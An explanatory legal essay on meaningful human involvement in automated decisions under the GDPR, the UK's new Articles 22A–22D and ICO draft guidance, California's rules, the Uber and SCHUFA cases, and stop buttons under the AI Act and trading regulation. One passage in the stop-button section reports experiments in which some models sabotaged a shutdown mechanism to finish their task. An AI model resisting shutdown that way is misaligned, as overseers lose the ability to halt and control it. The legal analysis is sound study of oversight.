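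The AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to its counsellors. As the Verwaltungsgerichtshof summarised it, the case against the AMS was that these guidelines were not binding and nobody could review whether the service followed them. In individual cases, the algorithm might still determine the result alone. According to IOE's *Austria*, a short summary from an international employers' organisation, the court confirmed that the sorting counts as automated decision-making under Article 22. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) links this case to SCHUFA. If IOE's account is right, an internal policy that "the counsellor decides" does not take a system outside Article 22, even when the counsellor and the algorithm belong to the same organisation.

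### What Uber said its staff did

Courts in Amsterdam have looked more closely at the reviewers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) describes three cases that London drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with the help of a drivers' union. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

The review Uber described sounds fairly serious. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that the two had to agree. In 2021, the district court accepted Uber's explanation and found meaningful human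 intervention.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. As BDK Advokati reports, deactivation ended the drivers' contracts and stopped them from working through the app, so it had both legal and significant effects. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

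WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its risk team in Cracow had investigated each case manually. But the court had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers in London, notes that this conclusion overturned the district court's finding.

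Both courts considered a similar account of Uber's procedure, but they seem to have differed mainly in what they accepted as proof. The district court accepted a description of the process, while the appeal court wanted to know what the staff had actually contributed. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR better, because controllers must be able to demonstrate that they comply. It also makes human involvement harder to prove for companies with good written procedures but poor records.

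Uber won against the fourth driver, whom it had interviewed before the deactivation. The interview made it sufficiently plausible to the court that a person had really intervened. This standard is not very demanding, since an interview can also be a formality. According to Uber, all four deactivations involved the same kind of software, protocols and review team, yet the court found that three were solely automated and one was not. It could only reach that result by looking at what had happened to each driver.

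According to WageIndicator, the Ola case concerned information about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and the allocation of rides. Across the three cases, the appeal court treated fraud scores, ride allocation and fare calculation as automated decisions. Article 22 still covered ride allocations even though a person could hardly review each one before a car sets off.

The drivers also wanted to know how the algorithms worked. According to Metikoš, the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. For those decisions, the companies had to disclose the factors and their relative weight in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. If a person had meaningfully reviewed the case, the driver could not demand this explanation, even if the algorithm had played a crucial part. Metikoš criticises this result and prefers the approach of the Austrian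 data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not solely automated.

The narrower reading gives companies another reason to claim that a person was involved. Levitina warns that companies that make this claim may not tell people about the automation at all, which would make it very difficult to discover that the human involvement was a sham.

### The 2026 fine against Uber

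In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the notice. It has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

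The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention. The legal question was therefore simpler than in the Amsterdam litigation, because the regulator did not have to judge whether a review was good enough. The regulator's view of the third condition is more useful to other controllers. It considered even a temporary block significant enough, since a driver earns nothing through Uber while it lasts.

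### The person at the dashboard

Suppose the lender with 40,000 refusals a day has a supervisor monitor a dashboard, and the supervisor can halt the system or reverse any refusal. The system refuses one applicant because of somebody else's debts, but the overall refusal rate stays normal, so the supervisor does nothing.

Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions about individuals, so the test applies to this particular loan refusal. Because the refusal significantly affects the applicant, it falls outside the article only if a person was meaningfully involved in it. Under the Working Party's test, that person must have considered the relevant data and been able to change the result. The supervisor could have changed the result, but did not know about the applicant and considered no data about them. The decision was therefore solely automated, and the applicant would have received the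 same refusal if the supervisor had been absent.

Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch leads to the same result, since this supervisor is only a switch and did not step in. They still see value in such watching, because a good supervisor would have stopped a faulty output, which gives some assurance about the outputs that pass. A supervisor who steps in and changes an outcome becomes causally necessary for it. So if the supervisor notices one refusal and reverses it before it takes effect, a person has taken part in that decision, but not in the other 39,999.

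### Could the human act at the level of the system?

Article 22 doesn't specify the level at which a human must act, so a lender could reasonably argue that setting and reviewing the rules counts. Suppose its credit committee sets a minimum score of 600 for loans and adjusts it every month after examining how many borrowers defaulted. When the software refuses someone with a score of 590, the lender could say that the decision is not based *solely* on automated processing, because it rests partly on the committee's judgement that 590 is too low. The committee has the authority and competence to change the rule, and it sees patterns across thousands of loans that no individual loan officer would see.

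Baum and Laux's framework leaves some room for this argument, because the role they assign to a human depends on how one defines the decision process. People clearly made the decision if it is the lender's policy, but if it is the refusal of one applicant, the committee only set the conditions for it in advance.

The lender's argument would leave Article 22 with almost nothing to prohibit, because people choose the purpose, data and thresholds of practically every automated system. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as its standard example of a solely automated decision. That example would make no sense if approving the criteria for refusal counted as enough human involvement, since somebody at the lender will nearly always have approved them.

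SCHUFA provides another reason to reject the argument that oversight of a whole system prevents its decisions from being solely automated. When national law permits solely automated decisions, the CJEU requires that law to include safeguards. These include measures for the system as a whole, such as sound statistical methods and steps to minimise errors, and protections for the individual, such as the right to obtain human intervention. The Court thus treated good control of the system as a condition for allowing a solely automated decision. It would be odd if the same control also meant that the decision was not solely automated, because the individual would then lose the right to human intervention.

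The Uber ruling also supports looking for human involvement in each decision, since a system-level test would not easily explain why the court distinguished between the interviewed driver and the other three. The CJEU did rely on a pattern across many cases, the finding that low scores almost always lead to refusal, and the lender might cite this in reply. But the Court used the pattern as evidence of what determined the outcome for an individual applicant. It did not suggest that a person who controls the pattern takes part in each decision.

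Still, these cases do not decide the point directly. Uber claimed that its staff had reviewed each driver's case, so the Amsterdam court did not have to consider whether supervising the software would have been enough. In SCHUFA, nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. A lender that relied only on its credit committee could therefore make a new argument, but it would probably lose, because the CJEU firmly rejected a narrow reading that would leave a gap in protection. Regulators in the UK and California have addressed the question more directly by defining human involvement.

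## Can spot checks, audits or rules set in advance count as human involvement?

Spot checks and audits do not count as human involvement in decisions that nobody checked, according to draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Designing the system does not count either. However, the ICO treats some simple rules, such as which payment cards a business accepts, as decisions that a person has already made. A lender that refuses 40,000 applications a day would benefit from a wide exception, but the ICO has not said clearly where the exception ends.

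### The UK's definition

After Brexit, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as the "UK GDPR". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

The EU prohibits solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them if the controller provides safeguards, including human intervention for those who ask. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data, and for controllers that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose the law has approved in advance. If a lender's refusals turn out to be solely automated, a UK lender can usually continue but must provide the safeguards, while an EU lender may have to stop. A strict definition of human involvement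 is therefore less of a burden on UK companies, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the ICO's views to the EU.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking of the decision", which are not in the EU's Article 22, make it harder to argue that controlling the system is enough. For example, if a credit committee sets a minimum score in March and the system uses it to refuse someone who applies in April, the committee has hardly taken part in that refusal.

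Other parts of the same Act support this reading. The police may sometimes withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Parliament thus treated taking a decision and reconsidering it as separate events. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision might therefore well fall outside that definition if an officer could open any file but never opens one. Parliament chose different words for ordinary controllers, so for them an unused opportunity to step in is presumably not enough.

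Anyone assessing human involvement under Article 22A must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict whether they will repay a loan. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. For example, a loan officer who sees "unpaid debt of £2,300" can ask the applicant for a receipt, but has little to ask about if the screen shows only "default risk 0.83". Human involvement can still be meaningful when a decision relies on profiling, but a quick look at the screen is less convincing evidence of it.

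The definition could also change without a new Act. Article 22D lets the responsible minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, stating that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could, for example, declare that checking a random 5% of decisions is enough, or that approving a case in under thirty seconds is not. The EU's Article 22 gives nobody such a power.

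### What the reviewer has to do

The ICO published its interpretation of the new articles on 31 March 2026, in draft guidance that includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). (ADM is automated decision-making.) For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can really affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
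- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria resemble the EU regulators' test of authority, competence and attention to the data, but the ICO says more explicitly that the reviewer should meet them every time they make a decision about a person. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

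In one ICO example, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the case began with an automatic flag. In another example, a factory's software predicts each worker's productivity and sets their pay for every shift, and nobody reviews or adjusts the amounts. The ICO treats those pay decisions as solely automated.

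The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it is still possible to change it. A bank can meet this condition if it holds the day's refusals until a loan officer has properly considered each one, but not if it sends them at once and an officer reads them the next morning, even if the officer has full authority to reverse them. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO concludes that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

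For the same reason, designing or building the system does not count. The ICO points out that design happens long before anyone makes a decision about a real person, so it cannot directly change a specific outcome. Entering the data does not count either, because a clerk who types an applicant's salary into a form has no say in whether the applicant is refused.

### Why a sample is not enough

The ICO rejects "ad hoc spot-checking" because it leaves some decisions unchecked, and those have no meaningful human involvement. Suppose the lender with 40,000 refusals a day has staff examine a random 2% before the letters go out. At three minutes each, those 800 files would take forty hours, or one day for five people. If their reviews meet the ICO's criteria, a person has taken part in those 800 refusals, but the other 39,200 are still solely automated.

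The ICO's reason applies to any sample, even a carefully planned one that a lender might argue is not "ad hoc". If the lender checked half of all refusals, nobody would have opened the files of the other 20,000 people.

The sample is still useful. If the staff find that eight of the 800 refusals were wrong, the error rate is about 1%, which suggests another 392 mistakes among the unchecked files. The lender can correct the eight and look for the fault that caused them, but it does not know who the other 392 people are. An audit can therefore improve later decisions without involving a person in the current ones. It may also be a valuable safeguard for automated decisions that the law permits.

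Choosing files by risk instead of at random leads to the same legal result. The lender might send every application within twenty points of the cut-off to a loan officer. Those applicants get a human decision, but the manager who chose the twenty-point band is not involved in the decisions on the other applications. Like an alert that fires only at low confidence, the method also misses applications that the software scores badly wrong but far from the cut-off.

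The UK rules don't prevent a lender from giving some applications a real review and automating the rest. But the lender needs to know which applicants received a real review, because it owes the others the safeguards for automated decisions. The ICO addresses a similar problem, where the same kind of decision affects some people seriously and others hardly at all. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. A lender with incomplete records of who reviewed what would be wise to do the same.

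Reviewing only unfavourable decisions also leaves a gap. The ICO's examples of legal effects include approving a benefit as well as refusing one. If a benefits office has staff examine every refusal but lets the software approve claims and set the amounts, the approvals are still solely automated significant decisions. An approval can still harm the claimant, for example by setting the benefit £40 a week too low.

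### When a person has already set the rule

The ICO's exception comes from its definition of a decision. Under that definition, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information in some way, not if it simply applies a rule set by a human. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, and the terminal rejects a customer's card, the terminal is only carrying out the business's decision. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, also reads the draft as excluding such systems from the rules on automated decisions.

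This is in tension with the ICO's view that designing a system does not count as human involvement. A credit committee that writes the criteria for refusing loans could argue that it has set a rule, so each refusal is a human decision and applicants are not owed the safeguards for automated ones. An applicant could describe the same work as only designing a system, which would make each refusal solely automated.

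The payment-card example is too easy to settle the question for loans. The rule concerns a type of card and involves no assessment of the customer. Rejecting the card would also rarely be a significant decision, because the customer can usually pay another way. For loans, the answer depends on how much the software has to work out about the applicant.

**A fixed income threshold.** Suppose the committee decides to refuse anyone who earns less than £20,000 a year, and the software compares that figure with the salary on the applicant's payslip. The lender can reasonably argue that this counts as human involvement, because the committee knew exactly what would happen to someone on £19,500 and the software only compares two numbers. An applicant can easily see why the lender refused the loan, and the committee is to blame if the threshold is unfair.

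The ICO's own examples, however, suggest that setting a rule in advance is not enough. It lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as having a similarly significant effect, and does not exempt refusals based on a fixed rule. The clocking-in system also used a fixed rule, flagging employees after a set number of late arrivals, but the ICO explains that the warning was a human decision because the HR manager reviewed the data. The ICO would have had little reason to cite that review if the employer had already made the decision by choosing the number.

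Fixed rules can also produce mistakes that someone reading the file would notice. An applicant may have earned £19,500 this year only because she was on maternity leave, and may be returning next month to a salary of £32,000. The committee considered people on low incomes in general, not her situation, and the software placed her in that group.

The source of the income figure matters too. If the software estimates income from bank transactions, it has to classify a regular £400 transfer as wages, rent from a lodger or help from a parent. A person still set the threshold as a simple rule, but the software has analysed the applicant's finances before applying it, so it would be difficult to say that it merely compares numbers.

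Now suppose the committee uses a weighted score. It awards 30 points for three years in the same job, 25 for owning a home and 35 for a clean repayment record, and applicants need 60 to pass. A homeowner with a steady job and one missed payment gets 55 points and is refused. A tenant with a steady job and no missed payments gets 65 and is accepted. People chose every number, and anyone could do the sum by hand, so the lender could still say that the software only applies a human rule.

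But the score weighs one fact about a person against another to judge how reliable they are, and the ICO regards that kind of evaluation as a decision. Its contrasting example is a lettings platform that analyses applicants' rental history, landlords' ratings, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals" before it allows or blocks a lease. The claim that people have already decided each case also becomes weaker as the score includes more factors. Ten factors with four possible answers each give more than a million combinations, and the committee that chose the weights cannot have thought about most of the applicants those weights would exclude.

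The lender's argument fails when the software is a model trained on past loans. Such a model works out the weights itself, and often combines the data in ways that nobody can easily write down. The committee may still have chosen the cut-off, say a predicted default risk of 8%, but the software has to evaluate the applicant before there is a risk figure to compare with it. In SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice likewise treated the score itself as the decision where it largely determined whether the applicant got a loan.

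The ICO's examples fit best with a distinction between checking a fact, such as which card a customer holds, and making a judgement about a person, such as whether a tenant is likely to pay the rent. The income threshold is hard to classify because the software checks a fact, but the lender uses that fact in place of a judgement about who will repay.

A practical reason to keep the exception narrow is that, if any fixed rule counted as a human decision, a lender could avoid the safeguards by replacing a sophisticated model with a crude threshold. The woman returning from maternity leave would then lose both the closer look at her finances and her right to have a person reconsider the refusal. A UK lender that uses an income threshold would therefore do better to treat its refusals as automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The lender's argument looks even weaker in the EU, because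 the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in SCHUFA.

In a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO considered describing the stages of automation and specifying which of them involve people meaningfully. This option also included a broad review of compliance tools, and the ICO rated the whole package as difficult to deliver. It chose instead to clarify the main concepts and leave further refinement for later.

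### Employers who thought a person was deciding

The ICO released a report on recruitment the same day it published the draft guidance. According to Inside Privacy, the report drew on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, research on public attitudes, and earlier audits of recruitment tool suppliers. Many employers described their software as supporting human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were making decisions with serious effects on candidates.

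The ICO's key finding is that many of the employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions" for part of the process (quoted by Chambers in *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*). The law firm Arnold & Porter adds that several employers did not realise this or did not acknowledge it (*UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

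An employer could easily make this mistake in good faith. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, the software picks the best 100, and recruiters spend a week reading those applications. The process looks fully human to the recruiters because they make real decisions about those 100 people, although the software alone rejected the other 1,900. The recruiters could perhaps have scrolled down to candidate 101, but under the ICO's criteria someone has to actually review that candidate.

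About thirty volunteers cannot show how common the problem is across the UK, and employers with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. The finding is still a good reason to distrust what companies report about their own oversight. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These answers do not show whether staff check every output or a handful, or whether they can change anything. Many employers in the recruitment report would presumably also have said they check outputs.

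In the impact assessment, the ICO seems to accept such labels too readily. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved in many of these systems. Its own recruitment report gives reason to doubt that inference, since the "decision support" label often turned out to be wrong.

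According to the survey the ICO cites, 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. Either the survey defined automated decision-making much more loosely than Article 22A does, or the remaining uses have people in the process whose involvement is not meaningful. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different legal consequences.

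### A draft with a statutory code to follow

The ICO's draft guidance clearly rejects spot checks, but it is provisional. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. In August, Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer, while the ICO's *List of guidance in development* gave winter 2026 as the date. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the ICO may still change its wording on spot checks or clarify the exception for simple rules. The previous version of the guidance remains available, but it predates the new articles.

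The draft's wording also gives companies a weak argument that case-by-case review is only good practice. The ICO writes that reviewers "should" apply its criteria every time, but that organisations "must" involve a person before the decision takes effect. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO's guidance deliberately uses "should" for good practice and "must" for legal requirements. The argument is weak because the ICO also states flatly that unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement, and meaningful involvement is the test in the Act.

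A statutory code of practice will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decision-making, and Arnold & Porter expect it to take effect in 2027. The ICO is also collecting evidence for the code about AI agents, which may take many small steps before anyone sees a result. Automated decision-making was one of six themes in its call for evidence, which closed on 20 November.

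### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has put its definition of human involvement into binding rules on "automated decisionmaking technology". The regulator finalised the rules on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 23 September 2025. The duties for businesses that use the technology apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

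The definition requires that the person know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse that output, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements overlap heavily with the ICO's criteria, although the ICO also specifies when the review must happen.

An auditor who examines one of the lender's 800 sampled refusals before it goes out could meet all three requirements for that file. The auditor may also have the knowledge and authority to review the other 39,200 refusals, but has not analysed them. Members of the credit committee may understand the scoring system better than any loan officer and have the power to change every threshold in it, but when they set the cut-off in March, they cannot analyse the output for an April applicant because it does not yet exist.

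## Does a stop button count as human involvement?

A stop button does not count as human involvement in the decisions a system makes while it runs. The EU, UK and Californian tests all require a person to consider the applicant's case, and the person holding the button has not done that, even if they have the authority to halt everything. The button serves a different duty, under Article 14 of the AI Act. Once that article applies, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

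### What a stop changes

Suppose the system that makes 1,000,000 decisions a day, about 11.6 a second, decides on loans. An update at noon introduces a fault. A supervisor notices it at 12:30 and halts the system at 12:40. This prevents further decisions but doesn't correct any of the roughly 27,800 the system has made since the update.

The system made about 20,800 of those decisions before anyone noticed the fault, and the remaining 7,000 or so while staff worked out what to do. Even an instant stop at 12:30 would have avoided only a quarter of the decisions. An automatic alert at 12:05, followed by an immediate stop, would have kept the total to about 3,500.

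Stopping the system doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. If the fault led to one wrongful refusal in every ten decisions, about 2,800 people need a new decision, and the lender may not know who they are. Reading all 27,800 files at three minutes each would take 1,390 hours, or an eight-hour day for 174 people. Running the files through the corrected software would be much quicker, but would produce another set of solely automated decisions. Every hour the system stays off also leaves about 41,700 more applicants waiting.

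In Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent people false debt notices, stopping new debts and repairing existing ones were separate steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the government stopped raising debts by the disputed method, and that a court later set aside a debt the scheme had already raised.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, all 27,800 loan decisions are solely automated, whether or not they were correct, and pressing the stop button does not change that. Pressing it also does not involve a person in the decisions it prevents, because those applicants are still waiting for a decision, which the software will make when the system restarts.

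The answer is a little less clear if the lender holds its refusals in a batch before sending them. A supervisor who blocks the batch keeps each refusal from taking effect, but cancels them as a group and leaves the applicants without an answer. A person takes part in the decisions about those applicants only by looking at their individual files.

The stop button is also not enough for Article 14, which separately lists the ability to override or reverse a particular output. That ability would help the people refused between noon and 12:40, because stopping the system would leave their refusals in place.

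### Who may press it, and when

Perez, a law professor, argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. For it to work, people have to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts.

An escalator is the simplest case, because anyone nearby can see the danger and press the button, but even then people may not act. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed for more than twenty minutes by a man caught in an escalator without pressing the marked button beside them, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

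Nobody at the lender can see the danger directly. If refusals double, the system may be faulty, or a different group of people may have applied that day. The analyst who notices the increase may not have the authority to halt the system, and the manager who does may worry more about the cost of an unnecessary halt.

As Perez points out, the AI Act requires the ability to stop a system but does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Article 26 does not settle these questions, because it requires the deployer to suspend a risky system but lets the deployer judge the risk.

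No public authority may operate the button. A national authority can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, and a recall can include disabling it. But the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply. In those three weeks, the lender's system could make another 21 million decisions.

The Act also requires the system to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define one. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a fixed order because cutting the power abruptly can cause the explosion or leak they wanted to prevent. Somebody has to work out what a safe state would be before a fault occurs. For the lender, it might mean holding unsent refusals, preserving the logs and passing urgent applications to staff. A benefits office would need a way to keep paying people while its system is off.

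A stop can also affect many more people than the problem does. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Similarly, if a lender's system had a fault that affected only self-employed applicants, and its software could not separate them from the rest, the lender would have to choose between stopping decisions for all applicants and letting the fault continue.

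AI agents are harder to stop because they act through several systems that different companies may control. If the deployer stops the model from producing new output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent's program may find another route. Perez also cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. These artificial tests do not show how common this is in ordinary use. But the stop, like the other limits on an agent, is safer outside the model, for example as a power to revoke the passwords and keys the agent needs.

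### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez then removed cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

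In 972 cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The others came from companies withdrawing their own products (76), government agencies (58), courts (41), and platforms or cloud providers (34). Microsoft, for example, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages.

Perez then asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the other 972 cases. In 340, somebody had the means and the power to stop it but did not. In the remaining 632, there was no way to stop it, though one was possible in principle. Of those cases, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. Authority was missing in 92% of the cases involving economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a tool that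 scored defendants' risk of reoffending. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, and nobody had the job of suspending it.

The 80% figure does not measure how often stop buttons fail, because the database collects cases where something went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm would often go unreported. Perez's rules also do not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. So a fatal crash that lasted seconds is in the same category as a biased scoring tool that ran for years, although only the second gave people much time to intervene.

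Language models coded the cases, which adds further uncertainty. The two models gave the same answer in about 80% of the retained cases when coding what had stopped the system, but in only 60% when coding whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa can look too low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but 0.32 is still weak.

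The two models can also make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and corrected five. Those incidents were chosen for their difficulty, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least reliable result, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it and the coding rules treated deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by default. If the real obstacle is that platforms cannot reliably screen such content, many of those cases would count as technical gaps instead. The finding that most incidents ended without a stop is much more reliable, and it holds when Perez counts only the cases on which both models agreed.

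Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stop duties in only seven. Three of these provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's AI law. Vietnam's law goes furthest in assigning responsibility. It requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and allows state agencies to order a suspension.

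Seven out of forty slightly understates how common stop duties are in law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which contains a stop duty, so without them the count is seven out of 27. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes and the detailed rules on financial trading.

### A field that regulates the system

Trading firms use software to decide when to place an order, at what price and in what quantity, often far too fast for anyone to approve each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires a firm to set limits before it uses a trading algorithm. These limits cover the number, price and value of the algorithm's orders, the positions it can build up and the number of markets it can trade in. Automatic checks must block any order with an abnormal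 price or size. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor the system while it trades, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

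These rules come closer than the AI Act to answering Perez's questions. The firm needs a written policy on using the kill function, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach whoever controls it. The rules also contain something like a definition of a safe state, since the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading and must plan how to manage the remaining orders and positions.

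A person's approval makes little difference to whether the EU's algorithmic trading rules apply. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that a firm is still engaged in algorithmic trading if a trader authorises each order but software set its price, timing or quantity. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that a person has meaningfully approved.

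ESMA also notes that AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so following the trading rules does not show compliance with Article 14. The rules are still a useful model. For example, ESMA says a firm must be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent, and this requirement would suit any deployer that buys its software.

### What a late stop costs

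The best-known failure happened at the US broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. The account comes from the findings of the SEC, the US markets regulator, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

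Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up. Their monitoring tool depended entirely on people watching it, did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

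The firm also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

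An order entered by mistake at Citigroup's London trading business ten years later cost much less, mainly because automatic limits stopped most of it. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. Limits that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion of it, and later controls suspended another $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest fourteen minutes after placing the order. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

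The human checks at Citigroup performed badly. The trader saw a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first eighteen lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion. The desk responsible for live monitoring did not escalate the alerts, and a second team sent its email about twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Two incidents are too few to show which controls work best, but in both, the people watching were slower than a preset limit was or would have been.

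### Why the trading model does not simply carry over

A lender could adapt many of these rules by having its system pause automatically when refusals rise far above the usual level, naming the person who may restart it, and writing down in advance what happens to pending applications. These measures would help the lender meet Article 14 if the system is high-risk, and they would have shortened the forty minutes in the loan example.

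Stop buttons work best in trading because the main danger there is cumulative. One mistaken order for a hundred shares rarely matters, but four million of them can ruin a firm and move prices across a market. Software can also detect the danger by comparing numbers, such as the value of a position, with a limit. A wrongful loan refusal, by contrast, can seriously harm one person without noticeably changing any total.

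Cancelling an order that nobody has executed yet is also a fairly complete remedy, since the firm can place it again. The kill function can't reverse a trade that has gone through, but the firm can usually sell what it bought and measure any loss in money. A refused tenant, by contrast, may have lost the flat by the time the landlord's software is working again.

The losses from an error also fall on different people. Knight's mistake gave some other investors worse prices, but Knight bore most of the loss, so it had a strong reason to want a better stop button. A lender may lose little by wrongly refusing a good customer, and the customer can't stop the lender's system.

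The trading rules protect firms and markets, and they give nobody the right to have a person consider a particular order. Perez observes that someone contesting a loan decision or a grade, however, wants that decision reconsidered rather than the model stopped.

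## If no one reviews decisions beforehand, can review on request make them lawful?

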